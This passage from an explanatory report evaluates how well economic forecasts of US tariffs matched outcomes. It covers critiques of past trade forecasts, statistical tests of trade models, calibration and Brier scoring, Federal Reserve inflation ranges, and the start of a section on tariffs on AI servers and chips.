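| Protected industries would gain jobs | +0.3% in heavily exposed industries; about 1,800 jobs in washing machines | Supported, but the gains were small |
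| Manufacturing as a whole would gain jobs | Exposed industries lost 1.4% relative to others by 2019 | Contradicted in the short run; unknown in the long run |
| $69 billion of production would return by 2024 | The tariff never covered all Chinese goods | Cannot be scored |
| Investors expected a 7.8% loss of welfare | None yet | Cannot be scored |

The CPA forecast of China's share of American imports can still be compared with the record. Ferry and Byers predicted that China would supply $154 billion of $2.8 trillion in American imports in 2024, or 5.5 percent. Its actual share was 13 percent. The gap is partly because tariffs were lower than they assumed, but UNCTAD also overestimated how fast imports would shift away from China, even for goods that did face the full 25 percent tariff. A forecast that overestimates this shift will probably also overestimate how many factories return to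 the United States.

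## Separating the tariffs' effect from everything else

In June 2019, a month after publishing their own forecast for a tariff on all Chinese goods, CPA economists Ferry and Byers criticized other economists' forecasts. They argued that for more than 25 years every major US trade action had come with an economic forecast, and that "in every case, that forecast has been wrong". Their evidence is a list of forecasts and outcomes.

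| Trade action | Forecast | Outcome, according to Ferry and Byers |
|---|---|---|
| NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico | 170,000 more US jobs | About 1 million jobs lost |
| Permanent normal trade status for China, 2001 | Imports from China up 7% in three years | Up 52% |
| Steel tariffs, 2002 | 200,000 jobs lost | 53,000 more jobs in steel-using industries from March to December |
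| Trade agreement with South Korea, 2012 | US exports up 30%, imports up 14%, smaller deficit | By 2018, exports up 29%, imports up 31%, deficit up 36% |
| Metals tariffs, 2018 | 400,000 jobs lost, output 0.2% lower | 2.68 million jobs added, output up 2.9% |

The Korean row contradicts "every case", since the export forecast was almost exact. In the NAFTA row, the million lost jobs are an estimate from Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned against NAFTA. Like the forecast, it compares the economy with an imagined one without the agreement. Other estimates were much smaller. The Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA at Ten* (2005) reports that most studies found modest effects at most. The models Kehoe and Kehoe reviewed in *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* had also predicted a small US gain, about 0.1 percent of GDP.

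### The four causes

Ferry and Byers fault the general-equilibrium models behind these forecasts for assuming that equally skilled workers earn the same in every industry. Under that assumption, a car worker who has to take a worse job loses nothing. Ferry and Byers cite a man from a closed General Motors plant in Ohio whose best alternative paid $13 an hour, about half his old wage. Many models do omit this loss, but including it would not necessarily make tariffs look better. Flaaen and Pierce found that the 2018–2019 tariffs eliminated more jobs at heavily exposed manufacturers than protection added, and a model that leaves out the higher pay in those jobs understates the loss.

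The models also leave out factories that move abroad. One pre-NAFTA study predicted that American clothing makers would be among the main winners, but clothing employment fell 45 percent between 1994 and 2000, partly because firms moved production to Mexico. The Trade Commission's 2023 tariff models of chips and computers had a similar gap, since they left out new factories.

Their complaint about pass-through is weaker. Steel prices rose 25 to 50 percent in the summer of 2018, but new car prices rose only about 1 percent, and Ferry and Byers conclude that carmakers absorbed the cost. But if steel makes up 4 percent of a car's price, a 25 percent rise in steel prices adds only 1 percent to the cost of the car, so carmakers could have passed on the full dollar increase.

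They are right about their last cause, presentation. In 2003 Trade Partnership Worldwide wrote that 200,000 Americans "lost their jobs to higher steel prices during 2002". The figure was a model's estimate, though the wording makes it sound like a count. In the same study, the firm admitted that there wasn't enough data to measure how much the tariffs had contributed to the price rises.

### Why forecast and outcome can't be compared directly

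The table has a flaw that none of the four causes covers. A trade model usually estimates the effect of one policy, but official statistics record the effect of everything that happened:

observed change = effect of the policy + effect of everything else

China's trade status is an example. Imports from China grew 52 percent from 2000 to 2003, but they had grown about 60 percent in the previous three years. If the 7 percent forecast covered only the policy's effect, and imports would otherwise have grown 42 percent, the forecast would have been right (1.42 × 1.07 = 1.52). It may still have been badly wrong, but the 52 percent growth doesn't show that.

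The Korean forecast looks better or worse depending on the year. The US trade deficit with Korea was $13.2 billion in 2011 and $28.3 billion in 2015, according to CEPR, a Washington think tank also critical of the official forecast. By 2018 it was back to $17.9 billion, with the agreement still in force. Something other than the agreement must have moved the deficit by about $10 billion, more than the $3.65 billion improvement the Trade Commission had forecast.

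Ferry and Byers propose forecasting actual GDP and employment, including normal growth, so that anyone could check the forecasts against official statistics. But an error in such a forecast would reveal little about the tariffs' effects. A 2019 forecast of American employment in 2020 was bound to be wrong because of the pandemic, however well the forecasters understood tariffs.

### Solar panels in 2018

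Within months, other factors were affecting solar panel prices more than the tariff was. Trump approved the 30 percent tariff on imported panels on January 22, 2018. The next day, the consultancy GTM Research estimated that the tariff would add about $0.10 per watt to panel prices in its first year, according to pv magazine's *GTM Research predicts 11% reduction in the US solar market from tariffs* (2018). PV Tech's *US solar tariffs to hike module costs 9-10 cents in year one* (2018) reports that Deutsche Bank reached a similar figure, and that the increase was expected to shrink to 3 or 4 cents by the fourth year as the tariff fell.

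American panels cost $0.48 per watt at the end of 2017, so a reader of these forecasts might have expected about $0.58. By the third quarter of 2018, the price had fallen to $0.38.

Solar panel prices fell worldwide mainly because China cut its support for solar power, which left factories with too many panels. pv magazine's *What a difference a year (in PV) makes* (2018) reports that on May 31, China stopped new ground-mounted solar plants for the rest of the year, limited smaller projects to 10 gigawatts and cut its subsidy rates. Analysts expected Chinese demand to fall by as much as 20 gigawatts, according to NREL, a US government energy laboratory. That is nearly twice what the United States installed in a year.

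The table takes American prices from Fox Business' *Solar Panels Are Cheap, Despite Trump Tariffs* and world prices from the Department of Energy's *Q4 2017/Q1 2018 Presentation* and from NREL. The world price for early 2018 is calculated from NREL's finding that American panels cost 53 percent more than the average.

| Price per watt | United States | World | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2017, before the tariff | $0.48 | $0.30 | $0.18 |
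| Q1 2018, tariff begins | $0.47 | $0.31 | $0.16 |
| Q3 2018, after China's cut | $0.38 | $0.26 (July) | $0.12 |

Comparing the forecast directly with the outcome gives an error of 20 cents. Comparing prices before and after the tariff implausibly suggests that it made panels 10 cents cheaper. Using the world price as the counterfactual should help, because China's cut affected buyers everywhere. But the gap between American and world prices shrank by 6 cents, so this method also suggests that the tariff lowered American prices.

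The world price does not work as a baseline because the threat of the tariff had already raised American prices. Developers rushed to buy panels before the decision, and a global shortage of good panels pushed prices up further. SEIA, the solar industry's trade association, reported in its *Solar Market Insight Report 2017 Year in Review* that American panel prices rose 14 percent during 2017. Older duties on Chinese suppliers had also raised American prices. A fair baseline would have to predate the 2017 tariff petition and allow for those duties.

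Another approach is to take the tariff out of the price. If importers paid all of the tariff, a $0.38 panel cost $0.29 before it ($0.38 ÷ 1.30), and the tariff added 9 cents. That is close to GTM's forecast of 10 cents but can't confirm it, because the calculation assumes that importers paid the full tariff. A percentage tariff also adds fewer cents when panels get cheaper. At the July world price, 30 percent is 8 cents. Even a forecaster who understood the tariff perfectly would have been 2 cents too high, because a Chinese subsidy decision lowered panel prices.

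The price gap remained a poor measure of the tariff's effect in later years. According to NREL, American panels made from single-crystal silicon cost 54 percent more than the world average in the third quarter of 2019 and 75 percent more in the fourth, although the tariff was 25 percent in both quarters.

The forecast of solar installations looked more accurate than it was. In early 2018 GTM predicted that the United States would install 10.6 gigawatts that year, and SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report 2018 Year In Review* (2019) reports that it did. But GTM did not foresee China's cut, and many developers had stockpiled untaxed panels, so 2018 was a poor test of the tariff. Reuters Events' *US tariffs slice 7.6 GW off solar forecast* records that GTM expected the largest effect on big solar plants in 2019.

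In its longer forecast, GTM predicted that the tariff would reduce solar installations by 7.6 gigawatts, or 11 percent, from 2018 to 2022, which implies about 69 gigawatts without a tariff. The industry's later counts total more than 80 gigawatts. Installations therefore exceeded GTM's no-tariff baseline, but they might have been higher still without the tariff. Changes in memory-chip prices can similarly make it hard to judge forecasts of a tariff's effect on laptop prices.

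### Kehoe's correlations

A forecast for one product can't separate the tariff from a simultaneous shock, but a forecast for many industries gives more to compare. Timothy Kehoe, an economist at the University of Minnesota, spent years comparing models' predictions for each industry with what later happened. Kehoe (2014), in *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform*, explains the two measures he uses. One is the correlation between predicted and observed changes, giving larger industries more weight. It is 1 if the industries that the model predicted would grow most did so in proportion, and 0 if there is no relationship. The other is a fitted line:

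observed change = a + b × predicted change

A perfect model has a = 0 and b = 1. If a is large, the model got the average change wrong. If b is far from 1, it got the differences between industries wrong.

Horacio Sobarzo's NAFTA model performed badly. Kehoe compared its predictions for Mexican imports from the United States and Canada with the actual changes from 1989 to 2009, measured relative to Mexico's GDP. The correlation was −0.12, and a regression of actual changes on predicted changes had an intercept of 104 and a slope of −0.77. The model predicted growth of 9.6 percent for electrical machinery and 9.5 percent for metal products, but the actual figures were 66.3 percent and 94.8 percent.

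Ferry and Byers quote Kehoe's finding that the correlations for the models presented at a 1992 Trade Commission conference averaged about zero. The summary of his talk, *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, attributes this to the way the models scale up existing trade, so that a product a country hardly exports stays small. Of 1,855 products that Canada exported to Mexico, the 1,326 least traded made up only a tenth of the trade at first, but products like these grew disproportionately after the agreement. Kehoe found that an industry's share of little-traded products predicted its growth better than Sobarzo's model did, with a correlation of 0.47.

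This part of CPA's critique has the best independent support, and it also matters for tariffs. Vietnam's early gains from the China tariffs came partly from products it had not sold to Americans before. But the forecast errors don't all favour free trade. In *An evaluation of the performance of applied general equilibrium models*, Kehoe found that NAFTA models "drastically underestimated" the effect on trade. UNCTAD greatly overestimated how much trade the 2018 tariffs would move out of China.

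Kehoe's result for Spain, which Ferry and Byers don't mention, shows why a low correlation is hard to interpret. Spain joined the European Community in 1986 and replaced many of its sales taxes with a value-added tax. Kehoe and two co-authors modeled how these changes would affect consumer prices, running the model with the policy changes alone, with other known shocks alone, and with both.

| Spain, 1985–1986 | Policy only | Other shocks only | Both |
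|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with consumer prices | −0.08 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correlation with public finances | 0.99 | −0.70 | 0.92 |
| Predicted change in transport prices (actual: −4.0%) | +2.6% | −8.8% | −6.2% |

The model's results for consumer prices look worthless when it includes only the policy and excellent when it also includes the shocks, though it treats the policy the same way in both cases. A critic who saw only the first result would have rejected the model. The fall in transport prices probably reflects the 1986 collapse in the price of oil.

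The size of this problem follows from a formula. If a model has the policy's effect exactly right, and the other shocks are unrelated to it, then:

correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + variance of other changes ÷ variance of the policy's effect)

When the other changes have three times the standard deviation of the policy's effect, the variance ratio is 9, and a model that predicts the policy's effect perfectly has a correlation of only 0.32 with the actual changes. Kehoe could add the main shocks to his Spanish model because he knew what they were, but nobody can list every shock that hit thousands of traded products in 2018.

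### A test that leaves the other shocks unknown

Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, found a way to test a model without such a list. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2025. They start from the gap between what happened and what the model predicted:

gap = (true tariff effect − predicted tariff effect) + effect of everything else

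If the model has the tariff's effect right, the part in brackets is zero and only the other shocks remain. If those shocks were also unrelated to which goods the government chose to tax, the gaps should be the same, on average, for heavily and lightly taxed goods. Under that assumption, a difference between the two averages means the model got the tariff's effect wrong.

To check this, they need an instrument, which is a variable that depends on the tariffs but not on the other shocks. Here it is a score, z, for each price or other outcome. It is positive if the tariffs affected that outcome more than average and negative if they affected it less. The test statistic is:

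β = average of (z × gap) over all outcomes

If the model is right, β should be close to zero.

In an invented example, the United States puts a 20 percent tariff on routers and circuit boards but not on phones or laptops. Importers pay the whole tariff, so it raises the border prices of the two taxed goods by 20 percent. Other shocks also move all four prices. Model A correctly predicts a 20 percent rise for the taxed goods, and Model B predicts 10 percent.

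| Product | z | Other shocks | Observed price change | Gap, Model A | Gap, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | −1 | +15 | +15 | +15 | +15 |
| Laptops | −1 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Routers | +1 | +8 | +28 | +8 | +18 |
| Circuit boards | +1 | +2 | +22 | +2 | +12 |

β is (−15 + 5 + 8 + 2) ÷ 4 = 0 for Model A and (−15 + 5 + 18 + 12) ÷ 4 = 5 for Model B. On average, Model A's gaps are the same size for taxed and untaxed goods, and Model B's are 10 points larger for taxed goods.

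Kehoe's correlation is 0.80 for both models, because halving every prediction doesn't change a correlation. If the other shocks are five times as large, the correlation drops to 0.26 for both, but β is still 0 for Model A and 5 for Model B.

The shocks in the example balance exactly, but real shocks never do, so β will differ from zero by chance even for a correct model. Adão and colleagues calculate a standard error, which measures how much chance alone would move β. With four products, Model B's standard error is 6.7, so its β of 5 could easily be due to chance. With 400 products following the same pattern, the standard error is 0.67 and Model B clearly fails. Larger shocks make the test less precise but don't bias it. If the shocks are five times as large, the standard error for 400 products is 2.4, and Model B only just fails.

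The real instrument is more complicated because a tariff on circuit boards can also affect the price of untaxed goods. Adão and colleagues use the model's equations to calculate how strongly each tariff should affect each outcome. They also rescale z so that β estimates the average error in the model's figure for national welfare, as a percentage of GDP. The estimate has this meaning only if the model is right about the relative importance of different tariffs and wrong only about how strongly each outcome responds.

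The test was tried on 1,500 simulated economies with random tariffs and other random shocks, where the true effect of the tariffs was known. It rejected a correct model about 5 percent of the time, as it should at the usual significance level, however large the other shocks were. The correlation for the same model fell steadily as the other shocks grew.

They then let the true tariff effect differ from the one the model assumed. The test rejected the model more often as this error grew. But when the true effect was larger than the model predicted, the correlation also rose with the error, because the tariffs explained more of the changes in the data. In the four-product example, if the tariff truly raised prices by 40 percent and Model A still predicted 20, its correlation would rise from 0.80 to 0.94.

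### What the trade war cost the United States

Adão and colleagues applied the test to a model by Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues, whose 2020 estimate of the trade war's cost is among the best known. The model puts the annual loss from the 2018 tariffs and other countries' retaliation at $7.2 billion, or 0.04 percent of GDP. Buyers of imports lost $51.0 billion, but American producers gained $9.4 billion and the government collected $34.3 billion, according to *Updates to Fajgelbaum et al. (2020) with 2019 tariff waves*. Because the net loss is much smaller than the buyers' loss, a 10 percent error in the buyers' loss would change the net loss by about 70 percent.

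Published estimates of the loss cover different things:

| Estimate | What it covers | Effect on the US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Fajgelbaum and colleagues | 2018 tariffs and retaliation, per year | −$7.2bn |
| Same model | 2018 tariffs without retaliation | +$0.5bn |
| Amiti and colleagues | 2018 tariffs without retaliation, during 2018 | −$8.2bn |
| Fajgelbaum and colleagues, updated | 2018–2019 tariffs and retaliation, per year | −$24.8bn (0.13% of GDP) |
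| Same model | 2018–2019 tariffs without retaliation | −$16.4bn |
| Simple textbook formula | 2018–2019 tariffs, foreign prices fixed, no retaliation | −$32.9bn |

The $7.2 billion and $8.2 billion figures are close, but only the first includes retaliation. Without retaliation, the Fajgelbaum model shows a small gain from the 2018 tariffs, while Amiti and colleagues find a loss. The gain comes from higher American wages, which raise the price of American exports. The partial-equilibrium calculation by Amiti and colleagues leaves this effect out.

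The updated estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval of $8.8 billion to $39.4 billion. That range reflects uncertainty about the model's elasticities but assumes that the model itself is right. Adão and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing the model's predictions with 24,193 observed changes in import prices, export prices and tariff revenue between early 2018 and early 2019. The correlation was 0.04. If the model were exactly right, this would mean that the variance of changes from other causes was about 600 times that of the tariffs' effects.

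The estimated β was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.23. A correct model would produce a β at least that far from zero about half the time, so the results did not reject the model's overall prediction. They did reject two of the prediction's three parts.

| Outcome | Observed link with z | Predicted link | Gap | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export prices | 1.14 | 1.21 | −0.07 | No |
| Import prices, tariff included | 0.54 | 0.21 | +0.33 | Yes |
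| Tariff revenue | 1.14 | 0.37 | +0.77 | Yes |
| All outcomes, by effect on welfare | 0.50 | 0.35 | +0.15 | No |

The overall result is better than its parts partly because two errors offset each other. The model underestimated how much import prices would rise with the tariffs, which makes the loss look too small, and underestimated tariff revenue, which makes the loss look too large. Weighted by the number of observations, these errors contribute about −0.13 and +0.29 to β, and export prices contribute −0.02. Offsetting errors may be acceptable in an estimate of the national cost, but not in a forecast of import prices.

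Failing to reject the model is also weaker support than it sounds, because the standard error of 0.23 percent of GDP is about $43 billion, six times the loss that the model estimates. Adão and colleagues reply that the test can reject some other versions of the model, especially ones with a different elasticity of foreign demand for American goods.

But the test did not reject a version of the model in which foreign sellers have a supply elasticity of only 0.4. With the model's demand elasticity of about 2.5, importers would then pay roughly a seventh of the tariff (0.4 ÷ 2.9), which border price records rule out. That version raises the welfare estimate by 0.09 percent of GDP, enough to turn the small loss into a small gain, so the border price records do more than the test to settle the question.

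The test also assumes that the tariffs were unrelated to other shocks. Officials chose many of the first Chinese goods to face tariffs because they were advanced technology. If world demand for such goods was growing unusually fast, their prices would have risen even without tariffs, and the test could reject a correct model. The test would miss an error that is the same for every outcome, because z averages to zero.

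Even a clear pass would not have made the model a successful forecast, because Fajgelbaum and colleagues built it after the 2018 tariffs took effect and estimated its five main elasticities from those tariffs. A model can pass a test simply because it was fitted to the data used in the test. In the simulations, a wrong model failed a simple version of the test about half the time before fitting, but much less often afterwards. It still failed the version that Adão and colleagues prefer about half the time after fitting. In the real application, they found almost no overlap between the information used to fit the model and the information used to test it, so the model probably did not pass just because it had been fitted.

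Running the same test on a real 2018 forecast would require predictions for thousands of products, including untaxed ones for comparison. Trade Partnership Worldwide's April 2018 study covered only four product groups, all on the proposed tariff list.

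## Stating and scoring confidence

In April 2018, Trade Partnership Worldwide forecast that Chinese-made televisions would cost 23.0 percent more. It gave no range, so nobody can tell whether a rise of 18 percent would have surprised the consultants. Most industry forecasts from 2018 and 2019 also lacked ranges. Economists can measure how far off those forecasts were, but not whether the forecasters were overconfident. A few people did state their confidence, mainly the Federal Reserve's staff and a panel of academic economists.

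### Calibration, coverage and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between how sure forecasters say they are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. Interval coverage applies the same idea to ranges, so about seven in ten of the forecaster's 70 percent ranges should contain the outcome.

The Brier score measures the error in a single probability:

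Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open ranks its users with a version of this score.

The table applies it to six tariff increases that were pending at some point in 2019. The three forecasters are invented.

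| Tariff increase | In force by the end of 2019? | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 3, from 10% to 25% | Yes | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| List 4A | Yes | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| List 4B | No | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Lists 1 to 3, from 25% to 30% | No | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| All Mexican goods | No | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Imported cars | No | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

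Ann expected the government to carry out every threat, but it carried out only two of six. Ben was almost perfectly calibrated, since a third of the increases happened, but his forecasts don't help an importer decide which goods to order early. Cara distinguished the likely tariffs from the unlikely ones, but she was too cautious, because every increase she gave a 70 percent chance happened. If she had said 90 and 10 percent, she would have scored 0.01.

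Six questions are far too few to rank real forecasters. If the Phase One deal had collapsed and List 4B had taken effect, Ann's average would have improved to 0.41 and Cara's would have worsened to 0.16.

### Forty economists on who would pay

Chicago Booth's Kent Clark Center asks a panel of prominent American economists whether they agree with a statement and how confident they are, on a scale of 1 to 10. In May 2019 the statement was that the burden of the latest US tariffs "is likely to fall primarily on American households". Forty of the 43 members took part. According to the Kent Clark Center's *China US Trade War*, 20 percent strongly agreed, 65 percent agreed and 14 percent were uncertain, so nobody disagreed.

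Those shares give more weight to confident answers, which can hide doubt. Among eight of the members who answered the center's *Trade Disruptions* survey, for example, three strongly agreed (with confidence of 8, 6 and 9), four agreed (7, 5, 5 and 8) and one was uncertain (3). The uncertain member makes up 13 percent of the eight unweighted but only 6 percent weighted.

Calculating a Brier score requires converting the panel's responses to probabilities, because a confidence of 7 does not mean a probability of 70 percent. If "strongly agree" means a 95 percent chance that the statement is true, "agree" means 80 percent and "uncertain" means 50 percent, the panel's average is 79 percent. That average scores 0.04 if the statement was true and 0.62 if it was false.

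The evidence doesn't settle which score applies. Foreign producers hardly cut their prices, as Chicago Booth later reported, so the panel was right that Americans would pay. But the studies of shop prices differ on how much of the cost retailers absorbed. An economist might also count the retailers' lost profits as a loss to households, because households own the shares.

The panel's forty answers were also not independent forecasts, since several members cited the same two recent studies. Darrell Duffie of Stanford agreed with the statement but wrote, "The IMF says so. I'm not confident myself." The survey probably took place after List 3's rate rose on May 10, too late to count as a forecast of that increase. Robert Shimer of Chicago did add a prediction that the burden would fall on Americans in the short run but that some production would later leave China. The statement gave no time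 frame, so he supplied his own.

### The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts

The Federal Reserve's staff write a confidential forecast before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates, and the Fed publishes it about five years later. The January 2019 forecast, *Report to the FOMC on Economic Conditions and Monetary Policy*, and the June forecast both contain ranges and probabilities.

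The table covers the price index for personal consumption, the inflation measure that the Fed targets. Core inflation leaves out food and energy. The Survey of Professional Forecasters polls about 40 economists, and the outcomes come from the BEA, a government statistics agency.

| Forecast of inflation in 2019 | Core | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters, November 2018 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
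| Fed staff, January 2019 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 70% range from past errors | 1.8% to 2.6% | 1.3% to 3.2% |
| 70% range from simulations | 1.2% to 2.7% | 0.9% to 2.6% |
| Professional forecasters, May 2019 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Fed staff, June 2019 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 70% range from past errors | 1.5% to 2.1% | 0.9% to 2.0% |
| 70% range from simulations | 1.3% to 2.2% | 0.9% to 2.0% |
| Outcome | 1.6% | 1.5% |

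For the first kind of range, the staff add their past forecast errors to the new forecast. For the second, they run the Fed's main economic model many times with random shocks. The ranges were meant to contain the outcome 70 percent of the time, and seven of the eight did. But all eight concern the same year, and core prices make up most of total prices, so this is close to a single observation.

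Only the January core range based on past errors missed the outcome. It extended 0.6 points above the forecast but only 0.2 points below, because the staff's earlier misses had been larger on the high side.

A forecaster can always capture the outcome with a very wide range, so a fair score has to penalize width too:

interval score = width of range + distance of any miss × 2 ÷ (1 − stated confidence)

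A lower score is better. January's narrow core range scored 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 ÷ 0.3, or 2.1, and the wide one scored 1.5. In June both ranges contained the outcome, and the narrower one scored 0.6 against 0.9 for the wider one.

The staff also gave the odds of unusually high or low inflation over the next four quarters, alongside the odds from three models. FRB/US is the main model, EDO is a smaller one, and BVAR is a statistical model that projects from past patterns.

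| Total inflation over four quarters | Staff | FRB/US | EDO | BVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019: above 3% | 8% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| January 2019: below 1% | 17% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| Average Brier score (neither happened) | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| June 2019: above 3% | 6% | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| June 2019: below 1% | 11% | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| Average Brier score (below 1% happened) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

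EDO's January forecast scored best because it gave extreme outcomes very low probability and the year was quiet. Its June forecast scored worst because it ran to the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic pushed inflation below 1 percent. Neither result shows how well the models handled tariffs.

### The tariff effect inside an inflation forecast

The staff did estimate the tariffs' effect separately. In January 2019 they expected the 2018 tariffs to raise core prices by 0.1 to 0.2 percent by 2020, assuming rates on Chinese goods did not change. In June they estimated that List 3's increase from 10 to 25 percent would add 0.11 percent after two years, and that all the tariffs since early 2018 would add about a quarter of a percent by the end of 2021. Other estimates from early 2019 were similar or higher. BloombergQuint's *Trump's Tariffs Are Helping the Fed Close In on Its Price Goal*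 reports estimates of about 0.15 points from Goldman Sachs and about a third of a percent from the New York Fed.

Actual inflation can't show which estimate was right, because even the Federal Reserve staff's narrower January range for core inflation was 0.8 points wide. The tariffs also turned out higher than the staff had assumed in January, yet inflation was lower than they had forecast. Most of that forecast error arose before the May tariff increase. In their April report, the staff put core inflation for the year to March at 1.6 percent, 0.3 points below their previous projection.

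The June estimate is still more useful than most because the staff stated the tariff rate and the value of the trade. An extra 15 percentage points on $180 billion of goods is $27 billion of tariffs, so the estimate implies that each $10 billion adds about 0.04 percent to core prices. The 15 percent tariff on List 4A, which began three months later, would come to about $15 billion a year on 2017 trade and so add about 0.06 percent.

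The same report had two trade scenarios. With 25 percent tariffs on Mexican goods and the rest of Chinese imports, core inflation would reach 3.5 percent in the second half of 2019, instead of 2.1 percent. With a deal that removed the List 3 tariffs, it would be 1.7 percent. Neither happened in 2019, so neither has a score.

An older simulation can be roughly compared with later data. According to State Street's *Will the Fed look through tariffs?* (2024), Fed staff calculated in late 2018 that a 15 percent tariff on all imports would add just over one percentage point to core inflation in the first year, and that the effect would then fade. The Federal Reserve (2026) later estimated that the 2025 tariffs had raised core consumer prices by 0.8 percent by February 2026. The applied tariff rate had risen by about 12 percentage points by September 2025, and scaling the simulation to that rise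 gives a little over 0.8 percent. The match is partly luck, since the 2025 tariffs exempted many goods and changed several times.

Other surveys were too vague to score. *The Wall Street Journal* published its September 2018 survey eleven days before List 3 took effect, under the headline "Most Economists See Tariff Effects on U.S. Economy As Limited". "Limited" could mean almost any number, and about two-thirds of the respondents still named trade or tariffs as the biggest risk to their growth forecasts, according to EconomicGreenfield's *The September 2018 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey* (2018). VOVWORLD's *US economy is warned of recession* (2018) reports that nearly 71 percent of business economists in a mid-2018 survey thought the risks to inflation were tilted upwards, which does not give a probability.

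The Survey of Professional Forecasters does better because it asks each economist to assign probabilities to ten ranges of core inflation. In early 2019, the economists raised the probability they gave to core inflation being below 2 percent that year, and it did come in below 2 percent.

### Sponsors

Importers and retailers paid for many of the forecasts of higher prices, and a group representing domestic producers published the main forecasts of new jobs. Both sets of forecasts tended to err in the direction their sponsors favored.

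Much of this came from the choice of scenario. The Consumer Technology Association modelled higher laptop tariffs than the government imposed, and the Coalition for a Prosperous America modelled a tariff on more Chinese goods. A group can reasonably study the tariff it fears or wants.

The April 2018 border price forecast is the clearest check on a sponsored model itself, and it was within one point of the best later measurement. UNCTAD, which no importer or producer was paying, made a much larger error in forecasting how much trade China would lose. Sponsorship therefore doesn't explain the largest errors in the record, although there are too few forecasts of the same quantity to rule out a smaller bias. A trade group can also commission a study and leave it unpublished without outsiders ever knowing.

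The choice of headline figure probably misled more readers than the models did. Trade Partnership Worldwide presented its 23 percent rise in border prices, which covers only what the tariff applies to directly, as a rise in consumer prices. In *Inflation Undershoots Again in May*, the coalition's chief economist, Ferry (2019), cited overall consumer inflation of 1.8 percent as a sign that tariffs were not raising prices. That figure covers everything Americans buy, and Fed staff estimated that the tariffs would add only about a quarter of a percent to core prices over nearly four years, so the effect could hardly have shown up in one month's inflation. A shopper looking at a Chinese-made product needed a figure between the two, about 7 percent.

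### Writing a forecast that others can score

Each item in the table would have prevented a problem that came up with the 2018 and 2019 forecasts.

| State | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The tariff rate and the chance that it takes effect | Readers took a $120 rise in laptop prices as a prediction, and the tariff never came |
| The date of the outcome | UNCTAD gave no date by which 82% of the trade would move |
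| The product, by customs code | "Monitors" meant video monitors, not computer monitors |
| The price measure | Readers took border prices for shop prices |
| The baseline | Solar panels got cheaper after the tariff because China cut its subsidies |
| A range and its probability | "23.0 percent" gave no sign of how sure the forecasters were |

Forecasters should state the tariff rate they assume, even when it seems obvious. Kitco's *Trump's tariff blitz prompts 'firefighting' response from Fed researchers* (2025) describes a Boston Fed survey of small businesses taken just before Trump returned to office. On average, the firms expected milder tariffs than the ones that followed. If they planned their prices around those expectations, the prices were probably too low, even where the firms judged their customers correctly.

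A forecaster should also say what happens to the forecast if the tariff changes. Barbiero, Sheremirov and colleagues, in *The impacts of tariffs, then and now*, note that in 2026 the Supreme Court invalidated many of the 2025 tariffs. A two-year forecast that assumed those tariffs would last now has no clear outcome to be checked against.

A scorable forecast for wireless earbuds, written in August 2019, could have looked like this:

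- **Chance of the tariff:** 75 percent that the United States collects an added 15 percent on earbuds from China from September 1, 2019.
- **Border price:** if it does, importers will pay 12 to 16 percent more in January 2020 for the same models, tariff included, than they would have without it (80 percent confidence).
- **Baseline:** the price change of Chinese wired headphones, which are on List 4B.
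- **If the policy changes:** the range scales with the tariff rate. It is void if List 4B takes effect, because the baseline would then be taxed too.

The middle of the range is 14 percent, based on the finding that importers paid about 94 percent of the tariffs. The tariff took effect on time, so the first line's Brier score is 0.06. A forecaster who had chosen the end of February would have needed the last line, because the rate fell to 7.5 percent on February 14.

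Choosing the width of the range is the hardest part. The Fed's method needs a long record of past errors, and even with two decades of inflation forecasts, the staff judged they had too little data for a 90 percent range. Tariff forecasters have far less data, but they can rerun the model with high and low elasticities, as UNCTAD's handbook recommends, and then widen the result to allow for what the model leaves out.

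Measurement uncertainty also limits how precisely forecasts can be scored. The best estimate of the border price rise from a 25 percent tariff has an uncertainty range of 22.2 to 24.7 percent, so nobody can be certain whether the outcome fell within a forecast range of 23 to 24 percent.

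## Forecasting tariffs and export controls on AI hardware

An AI server is a rack-mounted computer built around accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. The United States imports more than 95 percent of its servers, mostly from Taiwan and Mexico. A 2026 tariff on advanced chips exempted nearly all of them, and industry groups and think tanks forecast the effects of ending that exemption. It is too early to judge those forecasts, but some have the same faults as the 2019 laptop forecasts.

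### The policy in December 2026

On January 14, 2026, Trump used Section 232, the law behind the metals tariffs, to put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips. The tariff covers three customs codes for computer processing units and parts, according to the legal text reproduced in Gomsa (2026). Only logic chips within specified ranges of performance and memory bandwidth qualify, so the tariff applies to AI accelerators but not laptops (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). The White House named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

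The order exempts seven uses: US data centres, research, startups, repairs, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector. The data-centre exemption, which applies only to sites above 100 megawatts, is by far the most valuable. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers brought $143.2 billion of processing units into the country in the first half of 2026 and paid almost none of the tariff.

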